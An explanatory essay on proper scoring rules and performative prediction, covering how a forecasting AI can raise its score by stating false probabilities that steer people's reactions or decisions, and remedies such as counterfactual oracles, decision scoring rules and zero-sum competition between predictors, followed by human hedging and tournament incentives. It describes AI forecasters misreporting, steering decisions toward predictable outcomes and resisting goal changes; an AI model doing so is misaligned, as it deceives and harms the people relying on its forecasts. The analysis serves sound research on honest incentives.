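Unlike a student's prediction of the language model's misreadings, a forecast that people act on can change the outcome that the firm later scores it against. This breaks the third condition on the checklist for separable rules, and the AI may then score best by stating a number it knows is false.

### A false number that pays off elsewhere

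Suppose the firm publishes two of the AI's estimates: q₁, the probability that a storm will close the port on Friday, and q₂, the probability that the port will run out of fuel that week. The storm has a probability of 0.5 whatever the AI says. The fuel shortage depends on q₁, because captains who expect a closure fill their tanks early. Its probability is

r = 0.5 + 0.2(q₁ − 0.5).

The firm scores both estimates with f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu. The AI knows how people will react to q₁, so its best q₂ is r, which earns r² on average. Its expected total is therefore

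−q₁² + q₁ + (0.4 + 0.2q₁)².

The derivative with respect to q₁ is 1.16 − 1.92q₁, which is zero at q₁ = 1.16/1.92, or about 0.604. Overstating the probability of a storm lowers the AI's expected score on the first estimate by about 0.011. But it also raises the probability of a fuel shortage to about 0.521, which raises the expected score on the second estimate by about 0.021. The expected total rises from 0.500 to 0.510.

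The AI's storm estimate is false, even though nobody can influence the storm. When the AI reports 60 percent, storms close the port only half the time. Its fuel estimate is accurate, because it reports 52.1 percent and the port runs out of fuel that often. If the firm checked only the fuel estimate, on the grounds that people's reactions affect only that event, it would miss the error.

The distortion grows with the number of estimates in the message. If q₁ shifted the probabilities of five such events in the same way, the AI would do best by reporting that a storm was certain. It would lose 0.25 on the storm estimate and gain 0.11 on each of the five other events.

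### Why the AI has a stake in the outcome

A report under f is like a bet. Reporting q is like buying 2q tickets that each pay one point if the event happens, for a total price of q². Each additional ticket has a higher price, so an AI with no influence over the event stops buying when the price reaches the event's probability. But once the AI holds tickets, it gains if the event becomes more likely. In the example, the AI holds about one ticket on the fuel shortage and overstates the storm to make that ticket more valuable.

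The Brier reward equals f plus the term −u², which depends only on the outcome and makes no difference as long as the AI can't affect u. For a yes-or-no event, this term is like having sold one ticket, so the AI now holds 2q − 1 tickets overall. The event happening therefore raises its score if the probability is above 1/2 and lowers it if the probability is below 1/2. In the example, an honest storm forecast leaves the shortage with a probability of exactly 1/2, so under the Brier rule the AI has no stake in the shortage and would honestly report 0.5 for the storm. If an honest forecast instead left the shortage with a probability of 0.3, the AI would report about 0.56 for the storm under f, to make a shortage more likely, and about 0.46 under the Brier rule, to make it less likely.

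When u can take values between 0 and 1, the outcome-only term determines whether the AI pushes u up or makes it predictable. Suppose the AI's published numbers can steer the firm to one of two routes. On the first, 80 percent of the cargo arrives undamaged on average, with a variance of 0.09. On the second, exactly 20 percent always does. Under f, the expected scores for honest reports are 0.64 and 0.04, so the AI steers the firm to the first route. Under squared error they are −0.09 and 0, so it steers the firm to the second, where most of the cargo is damaged. f is better here only because the firm wants u to be high. If u were the damaged fraction, f would give the AI a reason to increase the damage.

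A term that depends only on the outcome can't remove the AI's stake at every probability. Such a term adds or subtracts a fixed number of tickets, but under any strictly proper rule the AI's holding must grow with its report, since otherwise it would have no reason to report 0.7 instead of 0.6. The fixed number can therefore cancel the holding at only one probability.

### Performative prediction and fixed points

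In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the outcomes they are about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives inflation, crime and mortality as examples. A forecast of more crime in an area may bring more police there, which changes how much crime there is.

Let r(q) now be the probability of an event after people have reacted to a report q about that same event. A report is a *fixed point* if r(q) = q, meaning it is still accurate after people have read it. There may be more than one. Suppose captains stay calm if the AI reports a probability of 0.5 or less for a fuel shortage, and the real probability is then 0.2. If the AI reports a higher number, they rush to fill their tanks and the probability becomes 0.9. Both 0.2 and 0.9 are fixed points. Their expected scores are 0.04 and 0.81 under f, and −0.16 and −0.09 under the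 Brier rule. Because 0.9 scores higher under both rules, the AI reports 0.9 and causes the panic that makes its forecast perfectly calibrated.

This happens in general because, under a strictly proper rule, the expected score for an honest report is a strictly convex function of the reported probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the AI therefore always prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point available. If the rule treats the event and its opposite alike, as the Brier and logarithmic rules do, the AI prefers whichever fixed point is closest to 0 or 1. Hudson points out that a very capable AI could even kill people because that would make them easier to predict.

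There may also be no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. Any prediction above 70 percent is too high, because the patient gets the extra care, and any other prediction is too low. An AI that maximizes its score will report exactly 70 percent, so the patient doesn't get extra care and the risk of death stays at 90 percent. Under the Brier rule, this report scores −0.13 on average, while a prediction just above 70 percent scores about −0.41.

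### How far the report can be from the truth

It would be convenient if the AI at least reported a fixed point whenever there was only one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it usually doesn't. Suppose people's reactions make the probability of the shortage

r(q) = 0.3 + 0.2(q − 0.3).

The only fixed point is 0.3. The table gives the report that earns the AI the highest expected score under each of four rules. The second rule applies f to the probability that there won't be a shortage.

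| Rule | Best report | Probability that results | Largest possible gap at this strength of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| f for the opposite event | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Brier | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The last column follows from a short derivation. If G is the honest value, the expected score of a report q is G(q) + G′(q)(r(q) − q). Setting its derivative to zero gives

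q − r(q) = r′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The left-hand side is how much the AI misstates the probability. On the right, r′(q) is the strength of the AI's influence, G′(q) is its stake in the event, and G″(q) is how steeply the rule penalizes errors. A report strictly between 0 and 1 is accurate only if the AI has no influence or no stake at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if r is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, such a report is accurate with probability zero.

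If changing the report changes the probability by at most L times as much, the gap is at most L/2 under the Brier rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. Under f, it can be as large as L. If L is below 1, dividing each bound by 1 − L limits the distance between the report and the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations in which r was a straight line with a slope between 0 and 0.95. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst cases were as bad as the bounds allow. With a slope of 0.25, reports under the logarithmic rule were off by up to 5 percentage points. For steeper slopes the errors shrank again, because almost any report then came close to being true. The Brier rule often led the AI to report 0 or 1 even when the event was uncertain. The logarithmic rule prevents this because its penalty is unlimited. These simulations cover only one yes-or-no event at a time, and real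 reactions to a forecast are unlikely to follow a straight line.

A designer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing a rule with enough curvature, such as one with G′(q) = e^(Kq), which limits the gap to at most L/K, but the scores then become extreme. With L = 0.2 and K = 20, the report is never off by more than 0.01, but an AI that is certain of an event that doesn't happen loses about 460 million points, while an AI that is certain the event won't happen scores between 0 and about 1 whether or not it happens. The rule also doesn't stop the AI from choosing among several fixed points.

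These results all describe an AI that takes its own influence into account. Ordinary training doesn't directly encourage this, because it adjusts each prediction towards the observed outcome and treats that outcome as given. Treutlein and Hudson study this kind of training in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In the example with the fixed point at 0.3, a system that starts at 0.8 and repeatedly moves its report to the observed frequency will report 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.304, and eventually settle on 0.3. In the intensive care example its reports would never settle, and in the fuel panic example they could still end up at 0.9.

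Hudson lists several ways an AI might learn to exploit its influence anyway. It might search over predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Developers might keep the versions of a model that score best, which favors those that happen to make the world more predictable. A model trained only on historical data might start using its influence once people act on its forecasts.

### Predictions for a world in which nobody reads them

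Erasure, where the AI gets a score only for messages that nobody reads, removes the incentive in the storm and fuel example. Captains can't react to an unread report, so the fuel shortage has a probability of 0.5 in every scored case, and the AI does best by reporting 0.5 twice. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI with this reward a *counterfactual oracle*, since it describes what would happen if nobody read its answer.

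The drawback is that somebody usually does read the forecast. To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 fictional companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. When investors saw one, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict the profits, getting feedback only when its forecast was erased.

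The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for published ones. If all companies come up equally often, the average squared error for published forecasts is about 19. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the network correctly learned to say 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, the fixed point. The network's forecast was therefore 4.5 away from the self-consistent one, although its measured error was only 1.8. A firm that wants to know what will happen after publication has to work out the effect of publishing for itself.

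Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which avoids erasure by restricting the AI to a short list of answers that the firm considers safe to read. The answer can still affect the outcome, so this works best when publishing it doesn't change which answer is correct, and worst when the AI can make an unlikely possibility come true by naming it. Asking for several answers weakens the protection. If the firm thinks any message of up to 5 bits is safe and gets 5 bits from each of two AIs, it receives a 10-bit message, and some combinations may be dangerous even though each half is on the approved list.

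### Predictions for each possible action

The hospital could use a counterfactual oracle to find out a patient's risk if doctors follow their usual practice, but it also needs to know the risk with extra care. It could ask for a prediction for each option. Since the AI's message affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, a prediction for a given treatment should no longer influence the outcome it predicts.

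The AI can still influence which treatment the doctors choose, and they only see the outcome of that treatment. Under the Brier rule, an honest prediction scores −0.09 on average if the patient gets no extra care and −0.16 if the patient does. The AI therefore does best by correctly reporting a 90 percent risk without extra care and falsely reporting a higher risk with it. The doctors then withhold the care, so they never find out that the second prediction was false.

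Hudson credits the general result to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can reward a single AI for honesty if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. In their example, adapted here to shipping, a ship has a 0.5 chance of arriving on time by the northern route and 0.25 by the southern route. Under the logarithmic rule, honest reports lead the firm to choose the northern route, and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If the AI reports only 0.2 for the northern route, the firm chooses the southern route and the AI's expected score rises to −0.56.

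In the four-number message, conditional estimates were honest because a random device picked the string. The firm could do the same by choosing its route partly at random. A method from a 2011 paper by Chen and colleagues gives every action some chance of selection and divides the score by that chance, which removes any gain from steering the decision. But the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that everyone expects to go badly. Hudson doubts that people would go through with this, or that they would know their exact choice probabilities. If a bad action has only a very small chance of selection, there will also be very little training data about it.

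### Paying the AI for a good decision

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the single AI and the deterministic choice but ask for less information. The AI recommends an action and predicts its result, and the firm follows the recommendation. The Brier rule fails badly in this setting. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. In the paper's version of the rule, where higher scores are better, an honest prediction gets 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the AI recommends the bad one.

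They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a rule that always rewards the best recommendation can give the AI a strict incentive to be accurate about only one fact about the recommended action's results, the firm's expected utility. The AI can't also have a strict incentive to report the variance of that utility or the probability of a particular outcome accurately. Any additional reward for predicting those well would sometimes make a more predictable action more attractive to the AI than a better one.

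The rules that work amount to giving or selling the AI shares in the firm's project, which pay out in proportion to the utility the firm obtains. Owning shares gives the AI an incentive to recommend the best action. If the firm offers shares at steadily rising prices, the AI buys until the price reaches the expected value of a share, so the firm can infer that value from the number of shares the AI buys. One such rule, for positive utilities, is half of f(q, y), where q is the reported expected utility and y is the utility obtained. The tickets that caused problems in the fuel example are useful here because they now pay out for something the firm wants.

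For the two shipping routes, f gives the AI an expected score of 0.25 if the firm goes north and 0.0625 if it goes south, so the AI has no reason to understate its estimate for the northern route. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's result, since f isn't symmetric. But the firm learns little about the southern route, because the AI can report any number below 0.5 for that route without affecting its score.

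Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the method to several experts and find that the firm must not let them bet against its project, because an expert who profits when the project goes badly has a reason to give bad advice.

The drawback of decision scoring rules is that the firm has to put a number on how good each outcome was. Hudson argues that this is often hard, and that it may fail if the outcome changes what the firm wants or its ability to say what it wants. For example, an AI rewarded according to the firm's satisfaction could try to influence the people who report that satisfaction.

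### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's own method uses two or more AIs. Each AI's reward is its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. If the firm chooses an action whose outcome is easy to predict, every AI's ordinary score rises by the same amount and the differences between them don't change. An AI therefore gains nothing by steering the decision, though it can still gain by being more accurate than the others.

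The firm also needs a rule for when the AIs disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, it believes the most favorable prediction for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose two AIs predict the chances for the northern and southern routes, and both have the correct estimates of 0.5 and 0.25. If both report them honestly, the firm goes north and each AI gets 0. If only one reports 0.2 for the northern route, the firm believes the other and still goes north, and the AI that reported 0.2 loses about 0.22. If both report 0.2, the firm goes south and each gets 0, but either AI could gain 0.22 by reporting 0.5 instead, which would send the firm north. The two false reports therefore aren't an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no AI can raise its score by changing only its own.

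Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the firm takes the action it would take if it knew the true probabilities, and all the AIs predict the result of that action honestly. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions, and a large lie is risky because a rival can expose it. For instance, if one AI is far too pessimistic about the southern route, another can make that route look attractive enough for the firm to choose it, then outscore the first AI by being more accurate. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this with a symmetric score.

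The theorem also has several useful variations:

- With two AIs, the firm can average their predictions instead of believing the more favorable one, provided it has ordinary expected-utility preferences.
- If the firm is willing to choose at random among a few acceptable actions, it can get honest predictions for all of them without ever having to take a terrible one.
- For a long list of actions, the firm can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half would lead to the better result. It can find the best of 1,024 shipping plans with ten comparisons.

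Subtracting a rival's score also helps in the original storm and fuel example. Suppose the firm publishes the first AI's numbers and keeps the second AI's secret, and the second AI honestly reports 0.5 for both estimates. If the first AI overstates the probability of a storm by d, it loses d² on the first estimate. The probability of a fuel shortage shifts by 0.2d, which the second AI didn't expect, so the first AI gains 0.04d² on the second estimate. The loss is larger than the gain, so lying lowers its total score. If the second AI sees the published numbers before it answers, the gain disappears.

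### What the zero-sum method assumes

Hudson's main results require all the AIs to know the same true probabilities. If one AI knows less, the others can gain by steering the firm towards whatever that AI predicts badly. Suppose the second AI knows nothing and says 0.5 for both routes, and the firm averages the two predictions. If the first AI is honest, the firm goes north and the first AI gets 0. If the first AI claims a 0.2 chance for the northern route, the averages are 0.35 for north and 0.375 for south, so the firm goes south and the first AI gains about 0.13.

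Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but each copy must treat the other's answer as fixed. If a copy predicts that the other will always give the same report it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no incentive to be accurate. Each AI's goal must also be to outscore the other. If training gives them a different goal that they share, they may cooperate to pursue it.

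The firm also has to describe its actions in enough detail. If it asks only about the northern and southern routes, the AIs' predictions may still influence which captain it hires or how fast the ship sails. Finally, the AIs must not be able to affect the world except through their predictions. An AI that could delay the ship would have a strong incentive to do so whenever its rival predicted that the ship would be on time.

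### Hudson's toy experiments

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks. Each problem had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best given the predictions, but every action had some chance of being chosen.

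Hudson trained the predictors with the logarithmic rule. He deliberately let the training account for how each prediction would affect the decision, which gave the networks ample opportunity to learn manipulation. The first experiment compared ordinary scores with two zero-sum versions. In one version, a network competed against an identical copy whose answers the training treated as fixed. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different predictions and scored them against each other.

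With ordinary scores, the networks became the most accurate at predicting the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's utility kept rising.

The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy reduced manipulation about as well as training that ignored the predictions' influence. Competition between two slightly different predictions worked faster and led to higher accuracy and utility than ignoring the influence, and this difference was statistically significant. The two zero-sum versions did not differ significantly from each other. The results changed little when Hudson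 used the Brier score, averaged the predictions or added more predictors.

These experiments show that gradient training can find the honest solution in a simple setting, but they don't closely test the theorem's most distinctive claim, that the firm can always take the best action and still get honest predictions. The simulated decision-maker chose partly at random, so every prediction had some chance of being scored. In one check, Hudson restricted the choice to actions with above-average appeal and saw no major change.

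### Is there a simpler method with two predictors?

When Hudson first proposed the idea online, one objection was that a firm with two AIs can split the work. It asks the first for a recommendation and rewards it in proportion to the utility that results. It then asks the second to predict what will happen if the firm follows the recommendation, and scores this prediction with an ordinary proper rule. The second AI can't affect the choice, so it has no reason to lie. This works even if the two AIs have different information, a case Hudson's theorem doesn't cover.

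Hudson replied that the firm would have to specify its utility to pay the first AI, and that if we could do this reliably, we could just train an AI to maximize it. This reply is only partly convincing. The firm can rate the result after seeing it, so it doesn't need a formula for its utility in advance. The zero-sum method requires people to compare whole probability distributions over possible results, which is probably harder than judging one result that has already happened. It may also give the AIs a reason to look for actions whose predicted results merely look good.

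On the other hand, someone who picks an action after seeing the predicted results might notice a serious problem before it happens. The zero-sum method also works for a firm that doesn't maximize expected utility, such as one that mainly wants to avoid the worst case. But for a firm that can rate its results reliably, splitting the work seems better, because it doesn't depend on two AIs knowing the same things.

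### An agent that acts and reports what it expects

All of these methods are meant to stop the AI from using its reports to influence the world. Christiano asked for an agent that would openly act to maximize some quantity u and print how much of it to expect. In response, Armstrong's *AI printing the utility value it’s maximising* proposes an agent that is no longer boxed but sends its estimate through a channel with erasure.

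If erasure happens, the agent gets f(m, u), where m is the number it printed. As before, f rewards both a high u and an honest estimate of it, as long as u can't be negative.

Armstrong adds a small reward for u when people do read the message. Without it, an agent that saw somebody reading its message would have a goal only in a situation it knew hadn't happened. He gives the reading case a weight of one in a million. Since reading is about a thousand times more likely than erasure, it counts for about a thousandth as much as erasure in the agent's plans. The added reward makes the printed number slightly inaccurate, because the agent's reward now depends a little on how readers react to that number. A smaller weight would reduce this error but make the agent more likely to act as if it believed something very odd after people read its message.

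Armstrong admits that the agent doesn't quite maximize u, because it also gets more reward from information that improves only its estimate. Suppose one shipping route always delivers 80 percent of the cargo undamaged. Another delivers either 90 or 69 percent with equal probability, and the agent can find out which before it reports its estimate. The second route is slightly worse on average, at 79.5 percent. But its expected reward is about 0.643, compared with 0.64 for the first, so the agent chooses it.

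He also says that the design isn't safe. The agent can act freely in the world, and nearly all of its reward depends on nobody reading the message, so it would stop people from reading it if doing so barely lowered u, even if this did people great harm.

The method is also hard to extend to many estimates made over time. A single erasure covers every estimate in one message, but an agent that keeps acting and reporting would need further unlikely events for its later reports. If each report needed its own erasure with a probability of one in a thousand, three erasures in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, and the agent might start planning around the "miraculous" explanations that also spoiled estimates for very rare strings. Armstrong would prefer to reset the agent after each estimate, but this requires an agent that doesn't resist having its goals changed.

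## Experiments and tournaments with people paid for several estimates

The proofs for separable scores assume an agent that maximizes its expected total, but people often don't. Many would rather have a guaranteed 50 dollars than a 50% chance of 100, and for them the payments for different estimates interact even if each payment depends on only one report.

### Why a sum stops being separate

Suppose the shipping firm hires a human forecaster who believes a storm has a probability of 0.6. The firm pays her 10(1 − (q − u)²) dollars, which is the Brier reward rescaled so that she never loses money. If she cares only about her average payment, she reports 0.6. Now suppose x dollars are worth √x to her, so each extra dollar matters less the more she has.

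An honest report pays her 8.40 dollars if the storm comes and 6.40 if it doesn't. If she lowers her report slightly, she earns a little less if the storm comes and a little more if it doesn't. A small change from 0.6 barely reduces her average payment, and she values an extra dollar more when she has 6.40 than when she has 8.40, so her best report is about 0.58.

If she also holds a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the storm comes, an honest report would leave her with 18.40 dollars in a storm and 6.40 dollars otherwise. She therefore has a stronger reason to shift money towards the no-storm case, and her best report falls to about 0.50. This lowers her average payment by only 10 cents. A forecaster who valued money linearly would ignore the ticket, because her report can't change what it pays.

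The ticket could be an earlier bet or a choice in the same experiment. Another scored estimate can have a similar effect. Suppose the firm asks about two ports, each with a 0.6 chance of closing, and adds up the payments. If one storm would close both ports or neither, the forecaster's best report for each is about 0.575. If the closures are independent, the best report is about 0.586, because a high payment on one question can offset a low payment on the other.

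Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, give a condition that covers all smooth, strictly proper rules. Let Q be the forecaster's belief, and let U′₁ and U′₀ be the value to her of one more dollar if the event does or doesn't happen. Rearranged, the condition is

q/(1 − q) = Q/(1 − Q) × U′₁/U′₀.

The odds she reports equal the odds she believes, multiplied by the ratio of what a dollar is worth to her if the event happens to what it is worth to her if it doesn't.

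Changing the size of the payment does not reliably reduce the distortion. Armantier and Treich show that larger payments can increase or reduce it, depending on how a person's attitude to risk changes with income. With square-root utility and no ticket, larger payments have no effect on the distortion. Experimenters often keep the payments for stated beliefs small so that participants focus on their other choices, but small payments can make the distortion worse. If the firm pays the forecaster at most 1 dollar for her estimate and she holds the 10-dollar ticket, her best report is about 0.31 (counting only the money from the firm).

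### Do people hedge?

*Hedging* means using one answer to insure against a bad result on another. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, compared two ways of paying people to test whether they hedge. Some participants earned money for both a choice and a stated belief. For others, the computer randomly picked one of the two tasks and paid only for that one, at twice the exchange rate.

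Their first experiment used a trust game with 30 students in each group. A player could take a safe 10 points or trust a partner, which paid 14 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. Each player also guessed how many of the nine other people in the session would cooperate, and a quadratic rule paid up to 15 points for accuracy. A player who trusted could insure against an uncooperative partner by guessing a lower number than they really expected.

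Blanco and colleagues found no sign of hedging. When both tasks paid, 16 of 30 players trusted, compared with 17 of 30 when only one did. The average guesses of those who trusted were 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterwards. But the comparison of guesses involves only 33 people, so it could have missed a shift of about one person in nine. The rewards for hedging were also small. For typical levels of risk aversion, a player would gain from it only within a narrow range of beliefs.

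Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, had concluded from this game and a similar investment task that hedging was not a serious concern. The 2010 paper added a game with a much more obvious opportunity to hedge, and no longer reached that conclusion.

In the new game, two players each chose X or Y. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose X got 16 points and the one who chose Y got 14. Each player also guessed the other's choice and said how sure they were. At the highest confidence, a correct guess earned 15 points and a wrong one earned nothing. A player who chose X and guessed with the highest confidence that the other would too was certain to get 15 or 16 points, because exactly one of the two tasks would earn points.

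| | Both tasks paid (40 people) | One random task paid (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave answers that matched a hedge | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Explained the hedge in the questionnaire | 37.5% | 2.7% |
| Did both | 27.5% | 0% |

The difference in the first row is borderline significant (p = 0.058 on one standard test), but judging by the questionnaires, many people almost certainly noticed the opportunity to hedge. Some explained it and said they hadn't hedged because they expected everyone else to. They chose Y and confidently guessed X, hoping to win on both tasks, so the payment scheme also changed the choices of people who didn't hedge.

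In a further version, the players could make a safe guess that paid the same either way, and hedging almost disappeared, even though it would have been the better way to avoid risk. People don't seem to search very hard for the best combination of answers once they find an easy way to reduce risk. The rule for guesses in this game wasn't proper either. Blanco and colleagues chose one that encouraged extreme answers to make hedging easier to detect, so we can't infer from the percentages how often people would hedge under a quadratic rule.

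### When people can bet on the event

Armantier and Treich tested the effects of tickets and bets directly. They used a quadratic rule to pay people for estimating the probabilities of various results from rolling two ten-sided dice, so they knew the correct answers. Besides a control group, they ran treatments with high or purely hypothetical payments, a low or high bonus if the result came up, and a low or high return on money bet on it.

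The results were mostly in the direction that risk aversion predicts, but the sizes didn't always fit. People reported significantly lower probabilities for an event when they would get a bonus if it happened. Those who bet more on an event distorted its probability more. Higher payments increased the bias, while hypothetical payments gave less biased but noisier answers. Biases were also larger when the probabilities were complicated to work out, which risk aversion alone can't explain.

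Their theory also predicts that, for some range of beliefs, a person who can bet will give the same report whatever they believe. If the forecaster can bet on the storm at even odds, she will raise her bet until an extra dollar bet on the storm is worth as much to her as a dollar bet against it, so that Q × U′₁ = (1 − Q) × U′₀. By the condition for the best report, her reported odds are then exactly 1, so she reports 0.5. With square-root utility, she bets about 2.90 dollars if her belief is 0.6 and about 5.20 dollars if it is 0.7, but she reports 0.5 both times. The firm could learn her belief from her bet but not from her report. Armantier and Treich (2013) concluded that these distortions raise doubts about using proper rules in general economic settings.

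### Two repairs

Paying for one randomly chosen task removes the gain from hedging because the two payments can never offset each other. In the X and Y game, a player who thinks the other will probably choose X does best by choosing Y and guessing X, whichever task the computer picks. The economists Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy later studied when this method works in general. Their main assumption, called monotonicity, is that a person prefers one set of possible payments to another if some of the payments are better and none are worse.

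Some people don't treat the tasks this way. In the random-payment groups, four of Blanco and colleagues' participants understood the rules but still chose and guessed the same letter. They said they wanted to be sure that one of the two tasks would pay, which gave them a known 50 percent chance of winning. This fits *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown odds.

Random payment also leaves the risk within each task, so the forecaster with square-root utility would still report 0.58 instead of 0.60. In 2013, the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy, the *binarized scoring rule*, in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. For example, the forecaster could win 10 dollars with probability 1 − (q − u)². Since she gets either 10 dollars or nothing, she wants the highest overall chance of winning, and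 her best report is 0.60 however she feels about risk.

If the firm wants several estimates from one person, it should average her scores and use that average as her probability of winning a single prize. With a separate prize for each question, winning one would make another worth less to her, so her incentives on one question would again depend on the others.

This remedy fails if the forecaster has a stake in the event. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that it still assumes the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens, while ordinary scoring rules need both this assumption and risk neutrality. In the ticket example, the binarized rule makes things worse. If the storm comes, the forecaster already has 10 dollars from the ticket, so the prize is worth about 41 percent as much to her as it would be without a storm.

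| How the firm pays a forecaster who believes 0.6 and has the ticket | Best report |
|---|---|
| Money for the score, plus the ticket | 0.50 |
| Chance of a 10-dollar prize, plus the ticket | 0.38 |
| Coin toss between the ticket and money for the score | 0.58 |
| Coin toss between the ticket and a chance of a 10-dollar prize | 0.60 |

The coin toss requires the firm to control the ticket, so it can't help if the forecaster owns a warehouse at the port or wants a particular candidate to win an election. For these cases, Tsakas proposes a test that shows whether a report was too high or too low, but doesn't recover the true belief. A person reports the probability that the Democratic candidate will win, then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either the person gets a prize and the Democratic campaign gets a donation, or neither gets anything. In the second, exactly one of them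 gets something. Someone who values the prize more if the Democrat wins will prefer the first toss, and will also have reported too high a probability. Choosing the second toss means the report was too low.

### Explaining the incentives can make reports worse

Hossain and Okui's binarized rule did better than the quadratic rule in early tests, and many economists adopted it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether its incentives encourage honesty. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would pick a red or a blue urn with a stated probability, such as 8 in 10 for red. The students then reported how likely red was and could win 8 dollars under the rule. The experiment had several versions, with about 60 students in each. The researchers told all the students that accurate reporting would give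 them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained about the payment.

| What the students saw | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers about the payment | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw the numbers gave nearly twice as many false reports, and their errors tended towards 0.5. In another group, who saw their chances only after each round, the rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

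The table of chances makes a moderate report look attractive. If the true probability of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red and raises it from 36 to 51 percent if it is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 percent, but a student has to combine the two columns correctly to see this. When a calculator did this for them, the students no longer shifted their reports towards the center, which suggests that misunderstanding was part of the problem. Risk aversion didn't explain the false reports well, since the students' attitudes to risk didn't predict them. In another version, Danz and colleagues offered only the pairs of chances, without asking for a belief, and most people still failed to pick the best pair.

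These errors can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants weren't given numbers about the payment, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants were given the numbers.

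In the main comparison, the correct answer was on the screen, so students could be honest just by copying it. When there is no number to copy, people may also need incentives to think, so the results don't show that experimenters should always hide the payment rule. However, Danz and colleagues saw similar patterns when students had to update their estimates after drawing balls from the urn.

A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa) reanalyzed the data from the Pittsburgh experiment. A reanalysis can check the original calculations, but testing whether the effect holds elsewhere requires new participants.

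### Prizes for the top rank

Risk-averse people make their reports too cautious, but forecasting tournaments often make reports too bold. If only the top forecaster wins a prize, forecasters gain from taking risks because finishing second is no better than finishing last.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe a storm has a probability of 0.6, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report honestly, they tie and each has a 10 percent chance of winning. If one reports 0.61 instead, she wins whenever the storm comes, so her chance rises to 60 percent. With several questions, the best total score wins, so she wants her answers to be all right at the same time. If one storm could close five ports, exaggerating all five probabilities would put her either ahead of everyone or behind everyone.

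In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament scored like those on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One player knew the correct probability distribution for each of five numerical questions and competed against 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46 percent of the time. Shifting the center and changing the spread of one forecast raised this to 16.2 percent, and changing the spread of two forecasts raised it to 17.3 percent.

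These gains may be slightly too high, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many distortions, each tested in 5,000 simulated tournaments. With that many runs, chance typically moves a result by about half a percentage point. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions, since skill then matters more than luck.

They suggest giving out prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Jens Witkowski and colleagues had worked out such a method in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). If scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are n forecasters, each can win with probability

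(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance rises linearly with her score, so she does best by reporting honestly. In the storm example, with scores of 1 − (q − u)², an honest report gives her a 10 percent chance and a report of 1 gives her 8.4 percent.

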